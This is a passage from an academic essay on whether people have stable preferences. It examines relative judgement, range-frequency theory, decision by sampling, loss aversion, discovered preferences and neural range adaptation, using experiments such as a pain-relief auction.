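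Stewart acknowledges a problem with this repair. If people may use the item before last, they may also use the one before that, and a model that lets them use any earlier item includes long-term memory. He suggests treating relative and absolute models as two ends of a continuum in how long memory of magnitude lasts. The same ambiguity arises when the items are unevenly spaced. Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, accept that people then need lasting knowledge of how the categories are laid out, but deny that this knowledge has to link each magnitude directly to its label. Supporters of absolute models can reasonably reply that a lasting memory of the layout is the kind of memory they had in mind.

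In *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, Guest, Adelman and Kent used eight lines, each 16 per cent longer than the last, and asked participants how many steps separated each line from the one shown before it. If people name lines by judging the jump from one to the next, they should do this fairly well. They did it poorly, and the sizes of jump that gave them trouble were different from those that cause trouble in the naming task. In another task, participants saw all eight lines at once and picked the one that matched a target. Their mistakes were much more like the ones people make when naming lines, which suggests that people name a line by comparing it with stored examples.

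This evidence is not decisive, because people may be able to use a jump without being able to put a number on it. Guest and colleagues describe the overall evidence as only slightly against relative judgement. They consider SAMBA, a rival model introduced in *An integrated model of choices and response times in absolute identification* (2008), the most broadly successful. In SAMBA, people keep a lasting memory of the ends of the range and place each item between them, but on some trials they use the previous item in place of one end. People probably use both lasting memories and recent items, and their long-term memory for a single magnitude is rough enough that recent items make a large difference.

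### From sensations to ranks

Even if people do remember magnitudes, they may still judge them by comparison. Allen Parducci published a formula for this in 1965, known as range-frequency theory. A person's judgement, J, is a compromise between an item's position in the range, R, and its rank, F:

J = w × R + (1 − w) × F.

R is the item's position between the lowest and highest items, on a scale from 0 to 1. F is the share of the other items that it exceeds. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and researchers often find it close to a half.

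The pain auction, with its shocks rated 4, 6 and 8, is an example. In a block with low and medium shocks, the range runs from 4 to 6, so R for the medium shock is (6 − 4)/(6 − 4) = 1. It is also the worse of the two shocks, so F is 1. In a block with medium and high shocks, the medium shock is at the bottom of the range and has the lowest rank, so R and F are both 0. The judgement of the medium shock is therefore 1 in the first block and 0 in the second, whatever the value of w.

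Stewart, Chater and Brown took the idea further in *Decision by Sampling* (2006). In their theory, an item's value is just its rank in a small sample that the person draws from memory. To find that rank, the person only needs to judge which of two things is bigger and keep count of the results.

Suppose the sums that come to mind when you think about money are £1, £2, £3, £5, £8, £12, £20, £40, £90 and £300, and you judge a gain by how many of them it exceeds. A gain that rises from £4 to £14 passes three of these sums, while one that rises from £100 to £110 passes none. An extra £10 therefore feels more valuable when added to a small sum, as it does for someone with logarithmic utility. Stewart, Chater and Brown found that small amounts are much more common than large ones among the sums people pay into and out of bank accounts. On their account, the curve that economists attribute to a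 utility function comes from the amounts people encounter.

We can apply the same theory to the shocks. In the next table, each shock's rank is the share of remembered shocks that are weaker, counting a tie as half. In the middle column, the volunteer remembers only shocks from the current block, with equal numbers of each strength in that block. In the last column, half of the remembered shocks come from the current block and half from the whole session, in which all three strengths are equally common.

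| Shock | Memory of this block only | Half of the memory from the whole session |
|---|---|---|
| Low, in a block with medium | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Medium, in a block with low | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Medium, in a block with high | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| High, in a block with medium | 0.75 | 0.79 |

If volunteers remembered only the current block, they would have paid as much to avoid a medium shock among low ones as to avoid a high shock among medium ones. They would also have paid no more to avoid a medium shock among high ones than a low shock among medium ones. Their bids moved in the predicted direction, but much less. Assuming a longer memory corrects the prediction. In the last column, the medium shock's value moves half as much, and the high shock always has a higher value than the medium one. The same assumption corrects range-frequency theory. If people remember that the session's shocks run from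 4 to 8, R for a medium shock stays at 0.5 and only its rank changes, which again halves the movement when w is 0.5.

A longer memory would also help explain why the gap between blocks grew from trial to trial, because shocks from the current block would gradually replace older ones in the sample. But nobody measured how far back the volunteers' memories went. A theorist who can choose the length of memory after seeing the bids can fit almost any change in them, from none to the maximum. The habit model in the last section had a similar weakness.

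The longer memory is also hard to reconcile with the argument from naming tones. To rank a shock against one from twenty minutes ago, the volunteer has to remember the earlier shock's strength well enough to say which was worse. The relative judgement model was designed to avoid relying on this kind of long-term memory for magnitudes. Decision by sampling therefore doesn't follow from that model, although the same researchers proposed both. The errors also go in opposite directions, with people who name tones leaning towards the previous tone and the volunteers' prices for a medium shock moving away from the other shocks in the block.

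Watkinson, Wood and colleagues tested range-frequency theory on pain in 2013, using pressure instead of shocks. Each person felt three blocks of 11 different pressures and rated them from 0 to 10. The researchers varied the mix of pressures from one person to another. People gave the same pressure a higher rating when it ranked higher in its set.

The pain auction's two-shock blocks couldn't separate the effect of a shock's rank from that of its distance from the average. In a second study, Watkinson and colleagues got round this by using sets of pains with the same average but a different spread of values. Suppose one set has pains of 1, 6, 6 and 7, and another has pains of 3, 4, 4 and 9. Both average 5, so someone who judged each pain by its distance from the average would give the two sets the same ratings overall. Parducci's formula predicts higher ratings overall for the first set, because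 its pains lie on average two thirds of the way up their range, compared with one third for the second. People did give higher ratings when most of the pains were relatively strong, as in the first set, which matches the formula's prediction.

Ratings cost nothing, so people may have spread their answers across the scale without feeling the pain any differently. The study also doesn't show what people would have paid. But it does suggest that the whole set of recent pains matters, not only their average.

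### Can loss aversion disappear?

Decision by sampling also suggests a different explanation for loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Most people turn down a coin toss to win or lose $20. In many experiments, the possible win has to be about twice the possible loss before people accept. Economists usually attribute this to the person, but Walasek and Stewart (2015) thought it might come from the set of gambles used, because experimenters had often offered gains of up to $40 but losses of only up to $20.

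Suppose the eight possible gains run from $12 to $40 in steps of $4, and the eight possible losses from $6 to $20 in steps of $2. A gain of $16 exceeds only one of the other gains, but a loss of $16 exceeds five of the other losses. If people value an amount only by its rank, the loss matters much more than the gain, even to someone with no special dislike of losing.

Walasek and Stewart varied the ranges of gains and losses. When gains had the wider range, people showed the usual loss aversion. When the ranges were equal, it disappeared, and when losses had the wider range, it reversed, so that people seemed to care more about gains. If this is right, loss aversion, one of the best-known regularities in behavioural economics, depends on which sums the experimenter offers.

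André and de Langhe (2021) objected that the groups had judged different gambles. Researchers estimate loss aversion, or how heavily a person weighs losses, by fitting a formula to that person's choices. If the formula is slightly wrong, it can give different estimates for the same person when they judge different gambles. André and de Langhe repeated the analysis using only the gambles that every group had seen, and the differences in loss aversion disappeared.

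Walasek, Mullett and Stewart accepted this result in their reply, but pointed out that the groups had still accepted the shared gambles at very different rates. They also found that estimates of loss aversion were extremely unreliable and could change a great deal when they randomly split a large set of choices in two. So the range of gambles did affect what people accepted, in the direction that decision by sampling predicts, but these choices can't show whether it changed how people weigh losses or just made them more willing to say yes. The original claim that loss aversion disappears and reverses is therefore unproven, though anyone who believes people have a fixed taste for each gamble still has to explain the different acceptance rates.

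### Preferences made to order

Psychologists have also found preferences that change when only the form of the question does. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets. One bet might offer 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one chance of losing $1. The other might offer 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances of losing $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people chose the safer bet when they had to pick one but asked for more money to part with the riskier one, even in a random-price auction.

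This is called a preference reversal, and it means an economist can't say which bet the person prefers. One explanation is that people asked for a dollar amount start from the prize and don't adjust enough for the small chance of winning it. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that in cases like this people often construct their preferences to suit the question. A baseball umpire in an old joke says of balls and strikes, "They ain't nothing till I call them," and Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used the joke to illustrate the same idea.

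Slovic's argument works best for unfamiliar choices in which one attraction competes with another. Few people have a settled view on whether an 11 in 36 chance of $16 beats a near-certain $4. But if both bets had the same odds and one paid four times as much, almost everyone would choose the larger payoff and price it higher. Even when people construct a preference on hearing the question, they draw on some very stable desires, such as wanting more money.

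Chater goes much further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that people have no hidden store of beliefs and desires, and that the mind makes them up moment by moment. Part of his evidence comes from Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, who showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch, and many gave reasons, sometimes mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had. Chater thinks that if people can explain a choice they never made, their explanations of real choices are probably inventions too.

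The experiment is much better evidence about how people explain their choices than about what they prefer, since a person may like a face without being able to say why. The faces also belonged to strangers, participants had seen them for only seconds, and the choice had no consequences.

Chater explains why most people are fairly predictable by arguing that the mind reuses its past improvisations as precedents, as a judge follows earlier cases. A woman who has turned down loud parties for twenty years will probably turn down the next one because she remembers the others. But her memory of those decisions is stored, and it steadily shapes what she does. Even if she never looked up a value for parties, it is hard to deny that her preference is stable over time, which is enough for many practical purposes.

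### Choosing without utilities

Srivastava, Vul and Schrater (2014), in *Magnitude-sensitive preference formation*, tried to turn this kind of view into a working model. They treat the prices that Vlaev and colleagues found as the most straightforward refutation of the idea that each object has its own utility. Instead of utilities, their model records which options won in which situations.

Srivastava and Schrater (2015), in *Learning What to Want*, describe the underlying method in more detail. It works out how desirable an option is in three steps:

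1. For each kind of situation in memory, it finds how often the person accepted the option.
2. It estimates how likely it is that the present situation is of that kind, judging by what is on offer.
3. It averages the acceptance rates, giving more weight to the likelier situations and to those where the option is common.

Suppose coffee is always available at work and at your grandmother's, and you take it nine times in ten at work but twice in ten at your grandmother's. A menu full of espresso drinks makes the work situation 70 per cent likely, so the desirability of coffee is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A menu with scones on it makes your grandmother's house 80 per cent likely, and the desirability of coffee falls to 0.34. You want coffee less, although neither the coffee nor your memory of it has changed.

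The record doesn't have to show what a person enjoyed. Srivastava and Schrater note that people may choose something because it was nearest or because somebody told them to, but only the choice itself matters for their account. They also work out when an ordinary ranking of options would describe such a person well, and so they treat the economist's stable preferences as a special case that arises from certain histories of choice, while people with other histories will look irrational.

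To explain how people value money, Srivastava and colleagues also assume that people prefer more money to less and encounter small sums more often than large ones. The value of a sum is then the share of other sums that it exceeds. This closely resembles decision by sampling and produces the same curve, steep at first and then flatter. The researchers used it to predict choices between a safe sum and a gamble in 35 experiments of 70 to 100 people each. In 34 of them, the predicted share of people choosing the gamble was within one standard deviation of the actual share.

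The model fits well partly because Srivastava and colleagues chose the exact shape of the money curve to match the data, borrowed an existing formula for how people distort probabilities, and assumed that people choose at random a quarter of the time. They also say that their curve amounts in practice to a classical utility function. An economist who started with a utility function of that shape would have made the same predictions, so we can't tell from the gambles which account of the curve's origin is correct.

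A more distinctive prediction is that people will hesitate to buy a MacBook for $100 because the price is unfamiliar. But a buyer with stable preferences might also hesitate, suspecting that the laptop was broken or stolen. The model also predicts that the amount people are willing to pay for something will become more stable as they gain experience of buying it. Srivastava and colleagues think this is why psychologists keep finding unstable valuations of unusual goods in laboratories, while economists find more stable ones in real markets. If they are right, auctions of pain relief are close to the worst case for stability, and economists shouldn't assume that what people will pay for bread is equally unstable.

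Srivastava and colleagues never fitted their model to the pain auction, even though they open their paper with it. The auction results refute the claim that each shock has one price regardless of context, but they don't refute utility functions in general, since the habit model includes a utility function.

Pain is also hard to explain with a theory in which preferences come from past choices. Garagnani's participants had never chosen whether to take electric shocks for money, yet those who felt the stronger shock still asked for more money. Srivastava and Schrater accept that some preferences need no such history, and observe that even an infant can recognise an injection as unpleasant. For pain, at least, some of the value seems to come from the body, before the person has any past choices to draw on.

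## The view that stable preferences lie beneath changing valuations

Many economists accept that people's bids change but believe their underlying preferences are stable. They think a person's valuation changes because her circumstances have changed, she hasn't yet worked out what she wants, or she has misunderstood the auction.

### Fixed tastes and changing circumstances

Stigler and Becker (1977) put the boldest version of this view in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"). They take the title to mean that tastes hardly change over time or differ between people, so there is no more point in arguing about them than about the Rocky Mountains. People usually quote the phrase to say that tastes are personal and beyond argument. On Stigler and Becker's view, an economist who sees two people behave differently should keep looking for a difference in prices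 or incomes until she finds one.

Stigler and Becker keep tastes stable by defining them over what a household produces rather than the goods it buys. In their theory, a household wants a concert ticket only because it can combine the ticket with time and skill to produce something else, such as the enjoyment of music. This enjoyment has no market price, but it has a shadow price, which is the cost to the household of producing a little more of it.

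Music was a hard case for them, because the economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the more he is likely to want. Stigler and Becker write the listener's utility as U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. Appreciation depends on listening time, t, and on skill at listening, S:

M = M(t, S), where S depends on how much music the person has appreciated before.

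The function U stays the same throughout the listener's life. Only S grows, and Stigler and Becker call this kind of skill consumption capital.

Suppose an hour of a listener's time is worth £12. As a beginner, she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of music, so each unit costs her £12. After years of concerts, she gets three units from an hour, so each costs £4. She now wants more appreciation because it has become cheaper. If she goes from two units a week to nine, her listening time rises from two hours to three. If she goes to only four and a half, it falls to an hour and a half, even though she gets more appreciation than before.

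Heroin works the other way in the theory, because using it reduces a person's capacity for later euphoria. Suppose a dose gives a new user four units of euphoria and an experienced user only two. Someone who wanted four units at first, and settles for three once each unit costs twice as much, will go from one dose to one and a half, taking more heroin but getting less euphoria. Stigler and Becker argue that use grows because the user's demand for euphoria was insensitive to price from the start, which reverses the usual claim that addiction makes users insensitive to price.

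They treat habits in the same spirit. A shopper who always buys from the same shop may seem to be attached to it, but comparing prices takes time. Let C be the cost of one search, p the price of the item and δ the rate at which a good deal goes stale with each purchase. The shopper does best to search about once in every r purchases, where

r = √(2C / δp).

If a search takes £1 worth of a shopper's time, the item costs £2 and the deal gets 1 per cent worse with each purchase, then r, the number of purchases per search, is 10. She will look loyal nine times out of ten, even though she doesn't care where she shops. Stigler and Becker also argue that advertising changes what people believe they are getting for their money, and that fashion serves a constant desire for social distinction.

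One testable prediction of their theory is that taxes have a relatively small effect on how much of a harmful drug addicts use. Becker, Michael Grossman and Kevin Murphy later estimated that a permanent 10 per cent rise in the price of cigarettes reduces smoking by 4 per cent in the short run and 7.5 per cent in the long run, which is not a very small effect. By then Becker and Murphy had a different model, in which past smoking makes present smoking more desirable and the response to price grows over time. Both models treat tastes as fixed, so these estimates can help economists choose between the models but can't show whether smokers' tastes are in fact fixed.

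### A habit that people fail to foresee

The habit model of the pain auction has the same form, with recent pain as an input to one unchanging function. Someone who follows Stigler and Becker can therefore accept the contrast between blocks and still say that the volunteers' tastes never changed.

But Stigler and Becker's consumers look ahead, and some avoid heroin altogether because they foresee what it will do to them. A volunteer who looked ahead would see that buying relief now also has a later drawback, since she will be used to comfort when the next shock arrives. We can calculate how much this matters using the invented numbers that illustrated the habit model. Suppose she has just sat through a medium trial and expects two more.

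| What she buys | Utility, first trial | Utility, second trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief on both trials | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.37 |
| Relief on the first only | −0.37 | −2.72 | −3.09 |
| Relief on the second only | −1.00 | −0.37 | −1.37 |
| No relief | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

Under the habit model, relief on both trials is no better than relief on the second alone, and it costs more. A far-sighted volunteer who weighs the two trials equally should therefore pay nothing for relief on the first. The volunteers paid for relief throughout, so if the habit model is right about their utility, they can't have been looking ahead in this way. Alternatively, people may value comfort for itself as well as by comparison with what came before, which would give even a far-sighted volunteer a reason to buy relief. Both explanations keep the preference stable, but the first gives up the foresight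 that Stigler and Becker rely on, and the second gives up the simple habit model.

### What a stable preference still rules out

If an economist lets the utility function depend on a person's entire history, calling her preferences stable rules out almost nothing. Each of a volunteer's trials has a different history, so the function can assign relief a separate value on each one, and her choices can never fail the consistency tests of revealed preference.

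Stigler and Becker call their hypothesis of stable tastes trivial in one sense, since economists who adopt it are only applying their standard reasoning as widely as possible. They also call it a demanding challenge, because those economists can't give up on a problem by saying that tastes changed. The choice between the two views of taste, they say, depends on which is more productive. Plott, in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, defends rational choice theory on similar grounds. He accepts that direct tests can reject it, and says economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. That is a good reason to keep using a theory, but a much weaker reason to believe that a particular bidder has a fixed price for relief.

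The claim becomes testable when the economist says in advance which parts of the past count. Suppose only the previous trial counts. A volunteer should then bid the same amount to avoid two medium shocks that each follow a medium trial, whether the other shocks in the block are low or high, as long as her endowment was the same and she had bought relief on both of the preceding trials or on neither. This can be checked against the trial-by-trial bids. A difference between the blocks would refute the one-trial version of the habit model, but a version in which earlier trials also count would need a similar test of its own.

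The economist also has to decide what may count as an input to the utility function. She could include a random number printed at the top of the page, but she would then be calling a context effect a taste.

### The discovered preference hypothesis

Charles Plott, an economist at the California Institute of Technology, offered a more modest account in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He allows that people's first answers can be wrong about their own preferences. Someone new to a task acts on impulse, with little understanding of the situation. With practice, feedback and enough money at stake, her choices become more considered and begin to reflect the preferences she already had. In the last stage, she also comes to expect other people to choose sensibly. Plott calls this the discovered preference hypothesis, and he looks to psychology to explain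 departures from the general pattern.

The hypothesis is easier to refute than Stigler and Becker's, because it predicts that inconsistencies should fade. The pain auction is hard to reconcile with that prediction, because the gap between the two kinds of block widened during each block. A defender could reply that the volunteers never got the right sort of feedback, since they learned whether they had bought relief but not whether they would have been happier with the money.

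Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who with Amos Tversky had documented many of these inconsistencies, objected to Plott's division of labour. Kahneman thought that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recounts his argument, which compares choice with vision. People overestimate distances in fog, which shows that they use blur to judge distance. The same process makes them accurate on a clear day. A scientist who explained only the illusions and took accurate vision for granted would never discover how people see.

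This leaves open whether Plott is right about what people do after practice. Robert Sugden, an economist at the University of East Anglia, had been testing that with colleagues around the same time. He reports that people often kept violating expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under risk, even when they repeated a task for real money, sometimes in a market.

### People who misunderstand the auction

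Plott later found a different reason to distrust first answers. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) ran a random-price auction for an item whose value they already knew. They gave each participant a card worth $2 in cash and asked for the lowest price at which she would sell it. If a random price hidden on the card was at least as high as her asking price, she received the random price. Otherwise she received the $2.

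The best offer is $2 for any seller who likes money, whatever her other tastes. Only about 17 per cent of the 244 participants made an offer within 5 cents of that. After seeing the result, they tried again with another card, and the share rose to about 31 per cent. The wrong offers don't show that participants lacked a settled view of what $2 is worth.

Cason and Plott think many of them believed they would receive the price they had asked for, as a seller does in an ordinary sale. This is a mistake about the rules, and we can work out what it leads to. Suppose the random price is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, m. A seller who asks for b thinks she will gain b − 2 if the random price is above b, which has a probability of (m − b)/m. Multiplying the two gives her expected gain, which is largest when

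b = (m + 2)/2.

With a maximum of $6 she should ask for $4, and with a maximum of $8 she should ask for $5. Cason and Plott varied the maximum and found that offers rose with it. An outsider who didn't know the card's value might have concluded that the price range was changing what people wanted.

This confusion about the rules doesn't explain why bids doubled in the pain auction when the endowment and the range of prices doubled. Suppose a buyer wrongly thinks she will pay her own bid, b. If relief is worth v to her and the maximum price is m, she expects to gain v − b with probability b/m. Her best bid is v/2 whatever the maximum, because a wider range reduces the chance of buying in the same proportion at every bid. She would therefore bid too little with both endowments, but she would have no reason to double her bid. She would also halve her bids in both kinds of block, so the contrast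 between them would remain. Some other confusion might have affected the volunteers, but Slimani and colleagues also found that the price of pain moved with the range of offers, and their participants only had to accept or decline.

Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated Cason and Plott's results and then tried closely related versions of the task. The misunderstanding that explained people's offers in the auction couldn't also explain their choices in the other versions. The main finding still holds, since the auction failed to measure a known value of $2. But the finding is harder to use, because an economist has to know which mistake a bidder made to work back from the bid to the value behind it.

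If valuations change because people are confused about the rules, training should help. In 2005 Plott and Kathryn Zeiler gave participants detailed instructions and paid practice before asking them to buy or sell a mug. Owners in such experiments typically ask for about twice as much as buyers offer, but after this training the gap disappeared. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Sugden repeated the experiment in 2011 and also found no gap for mugs, but they found a clear, persistent gap for lotteries. The same people showed both results after the same training, so confusion about the rules probably isn't the whole explanation.

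### Experienced traders

John List looked for discovered preferences among people who trade for a living. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), he gave each of 148 visitors and dealers at a sports-card show one of two souvenirs, a ticket stub from a famous baseball game or a certificate marking a pitcher's 300th win, then offered to swap it for the other. He assigned the souvenirs at random, so about half of the people should have received the one they liked less and swapped it.

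About 45 per cent of the dealers swapped. Only 23 per cent of the other visitors did, which suggests that they had become attached to an object they had owned for a few minutes. Among these visitors, 47 per cent of those who traded cards at least six times a month swapped, compared with 7 per cent of those who traded less often.

These differences are large, but people who part with things easily may be more likely to become dealers. To address this, List later induced a randomly chosen group of inexperienced collectors to trade more, and they too became more willing to swap. He also found that experienced dealers swapped mugs and chocolate bars about half the time, although they dealt in neither. They can't have discovered their taste for mugs by trading baseball cards, so whatever they had learned was more general.

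Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard (2010) suggest that people learn not to be afraid of trading. In their practice rounds, some participants had to swap goods or lose them, while others could keep what they had. Afterwards, those who had been forced to trade swapped about as often as expected if ownership didn't affect their choices, and the others were still reluctant. If this explains List's results, inexperienced collectors may have known which souvenir they preferred but not acted on it, perhaps because they suspected that anyone offering a swap was getting the better deal. This supports the view that stable preferences can lie beneath odd choices, at least for objects that people can look at and compare.

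### Discovery or shaping

In a repeated auction, bidders usually see a market price at the end of each round. In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden pointed out that when bids settle down, people may therefore be discovering what they want or adjusting to the prices they see. Loomes and colleagues call the second process shaping.

Shaping can narrow the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices without anyone learning anything about herself. Many experimenters used second-price auctions. Suppose five buyers bid £2, £3, £4, £5 and £6. The market price is the second-highest bid, £5. If each buyer moves halfway towards it in the next round, the average bid rises from £4 to £4.50. In the matching auction for sellers, the lowest asker sells and receives the second-lowest ask. If the asks are £6, £7, £8, £9 and £10, the market price is £7. If the sellers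 also move halfway, their average ask falls from £8 to £7.50. The gap between the two averages shrinks from £4 to £3, and it approaches £2 if buyers and sellers keep adjusting in this way.

Loomes and colleagues avoided this in an experiment with lotteries by using the median as the market price. Half the bids are then above the price and half below it, so moving towards it brings bids closer together without pushing the group up or down. The gap between buying and selling prices still tended to shrink, which is consistent with people discovering their preferences, but bids also drifted towards the last market price. As in *Prices Need No Preferences*, other people's bids gave them no information about the goods.

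Loomes, Starmer and Sugden returned to the question of whether markets bring out people's underlying preferences in *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept* (2009), using the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic had found between safer and riskier bets. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with repetition, but preference reversals did not. If a market generally brought out underlying preferences, it should have reduced both.

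Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies*, found that a moderate amount of trading removed the usual preference reversal, but the opposite reversal appeared as people kept trading. They then tended to put the higher price on the safer bet even when they chose the riskier one. An experimenter who had stopped between these two stages would have seen consistent choices and could easily have reported that the participants had discovered their preferences.

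Both explanations predict that bids will converge, so convergence alone can't decide between them, but they differ over where the bids end up. Suppose relief is worth 30 pence to a volunteer, and she is placed in a market where the price is usually 20 pence or in one where it is usually 50. Her bids should end up near 30 pence in either market if she is discovering her own value, but closer to the usual price if the market is shaping them. A good test would randomly assign people to different price histories and see whether the difference between their bids lasts. It would also move some people from one market to the other, because a preference they had discovered should survive the move. Experiments with arbitrary starting numbers come close to this design.

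### How people settle on a preference

People's choices can also become stable without their seeing a market price. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied this with unpleasant noises, which are a useful comparison with electric shocks because participants again had no past purchases to remember. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points that participants would earn by listening to it, and these points made up most of their payment.

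The 84 students first encountered the noises 20 times, in one of four ways. One group only read descriptions, and a second read each description and then heard the noise. A third chose between two noises and heard the one they picked, but their choices were easy, such as 0.15 or 0.13 points for noises of the same loudness and length. The last group faced hard choices, such as whether to accept a louder noise for 0.40 points instead of 0.15. Everyone then compared ten new noises in all 45 possible pairs, marking on a scale how sure they were of each preference.

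Preferences developed and stabilised fastest among the students who had faced real trade-offs. In two further studies, preferences also became more stable when people made a choice and when they chose repeatedly. Steve Hoeffler and Dan Ariely conclude that economists describe experienced consumers fairly well, but that psychologists who think people construct preferences on the spot describe beginners better. They compare a first-time parent, who can't tell whether a heavy pushchair is sturdy or just awkward, with an experienced one who looks only at light models.

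This is good news for anyone who wants to learn stable values from people's choices, but it is weaker support for Plott than it seems. The students might have been finding out how much they minded noise, or they might have picked a rule during the early choices, such as "take the points unless it's very loud", and stuck to it. Either would produce consistent answers later. Hoeffler, Ariely and Patricia West reported in 2006 that early experiences can lead people to settle on different stable preferences. Someone who happens to start with a good experience tends to stay with similar options and may never find the ones she would have liked better.

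Showing people their conflicting answers is a more direct way to look for an underlying preference. Kahneman and Tversky claimed in their 1979 paper on prospect theory, their account of choice under risk, that people normally correct inconsistencies once they notice them. Kahneman gives an example in the correspondence that Sugden published. People on their way to the theatre are more willing to buy a ticket after losing cash than after losing a ticket of the same value. When he and Tversky asked about the lost ticket first and the lost cash second, people often changed their minds and decided to buy in both cases. When they reversed the order, people stayed with buying. Kahneman thought people saw their answer about the cash as a better expression of what they wanted.

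This was an informal observation, and Kahneman had a counterexample of his own. In a well-known problem about a disease, people's choice between two programmes depends on whether the experimenter describes the results as lives saved or lives lost. Kahneman says that people who saw their two conflicting answers were dumbfounded and couldn't tell which was really theirs. The volunteer who bid 30 and then 50 pence may or may not be able to tell which bid reflects her preference. An experimenter could show her both bids and ask which one she stands by, although Sugden doubts that people's answers to such questions depend any less on context.

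### Movers and their rents

The stakes in all these experiments are small, but Uri Simonsohn and George Loewenstein found a similar pattern in housing, one of the largest expenses most people have. In *Mistake #37* (2006), they used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running household survey, to follow 928 people who had moved between American cities. People who came from expensive cities rented more expensive homes than people who came from cheap ones, even after controlling for differences such as income.

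People who move from expensive cities may spend more on housing because they have savings that the survey missed, care more about housing, or don't know how little they could pay. Simonsohn and Loewenstein tested the first two explanations by looking at people who moved again within the new city. Savings and tastes should last through a second move, but movers from expensive cities tended to reverse the extra spending. The researchers also rejected ignorance of local prices as an explanation. Simonsohn found the same pattern in commuting. People from cities with long commutes accepted longer ones at first, then shortened them when they moved again.

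This is hard to dismiss as confusion about an unfamiliar procedure, since most adults know how renting works. The readjustment also suggests that a previous city's prices don't permanently fix a person's valuation. But defenders of stable preferences could explain the readjustment in different ways. Plott could say that the movers were discovering how much they wanted to spend, and Stigler and Becker could say that each mover had invested in knowledge of one city and needed time to replace it. Loomes and colleagues could reply that the new city's prices had started to shape the movers' valuations, just as the old city's had. Under all three explanations, two people from different cities would end up spending similar amounts because they now live among the same prices.

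### The same question months later

The simplest test of whether a valuation is stable over time is to ask for it again. In 1989, John Loomis did this for Mono Lake in California, asking the same households and visitors twice, nine months apart, what they would pay to protect it. The average amounts were not significantly different. Richard Carson and colleagues repeated a national survey about preventing another oil spill like the Exxon Valdez two years after the original, with different people, and got nearly the same results.

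A steady average is useful for setting policy, but it is weak evidence that individuals' valuations are stable. If half of the respondents raised their price by $20 and the other half cut theirs by $20, the average wouldn't change. To measure individual stability, researchers need to ask the same people twice and calculate the correlation between their answers.

Psychologists have done this most thoroughly for people's willingness to take risks. Renato Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking and retested 109 of the adults six months later. People's descriptions of how much risk they take were fairly stable, but their choices in laboratory gambles, which economists usually trust more because money is at stake, were much less stable. Alexandra Bagaïni, Rui Mata and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 review that pooled data from many long-running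 surveys.

A low correlation doesn't have to mean that anyone's preferences changed. Suppose volunteers' true prices for relief have a standard deviation of 10 pence, and each bid also contains random error with a standard deviation of 10 pence. The correlation between two bids is the variance of the true prices divided by the total variance:

10² / (10² + 10²) = 0.5.

The correlation between bids on the two occasions is only 0.5, even though nobody's preference has changed. If each volunteer makes four bids on each occasion and the researcher averages them, the error variance falls to a quarter and the correlation rises to 0.8. With enough bids, it should approach 1. If it levels off well below 1, people's prices have changed between the two occasions. Repeated bids can therefore distinguish a steady price with noise around it from a price that drifts, which a single retest can't do.

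A high correlation would not settle the dispute over context. If every volunteer bid twice as much in one setting as in another, the two sets of bids would correlate perfectly. Researchers who repeat a survey also usually reuse its wording, examples and range of amounts. Someone who works out her answer afresh from those materials will probably give much the same answer nine months later. Researchers would have to change the materials between the two occasions to find out whether she has a price that doesn't depend on them.

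## The view that stable values pass through an adapting brain

Many neuroscientists who study decisions think a person can have a stable value for something and still put different prices on it. The brain represents that value through the activity of nerve cells, which adjust their sensitivity to recent conditions. A camera with automatic exposure does something similar. It makes a grey wall look pale when photographed beside a black piano and dark beside a white sheet, but anyone who knew the exposure settings could work out the wall's true shade from either photograph. On this view, a bid for pain relief reflects both the person's stable value for relief and how their brain has adapted to recent conditions, so someone who knew the adaptation could work out the value from the bid.

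### Why nerve cells change their sensitivity

A nerve cell has a maximum firing rate. Suppose a cell that represents sums of money can fire between 0 and 50 spikes per second. If that range always had to cover sums up to £500,000, the price of a house, each pound would add one ten-thousandth of a spike per second, and the difference between a £3 coffee and a £4 one would be lost in the cell's random variation. If the cell instead uses its whole range for sums up to £5 in a café, each pound adds 10 spikes per second. The drawback is that 30 spikes per second now means £3 in the café and £300,000 at the estate agent's.

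Camillo Padoa-Schioppa reported in 2009 that cells in monkeys' brains rescale in this way. He recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, the region above the eyes where activity had followed a shock's rank in the pain scans. The monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey was indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple, Padoa-Schioppa could put both juices on a single scale of value. Some cells' firing changed linearly with the value of one of the juices on offer. When that juice came in a wider range of amounts, their firing changed less for each unit of value. This adjustment, which neuroscientists call range adaptation, let the cells' limited range of firing still cover everything on offer.

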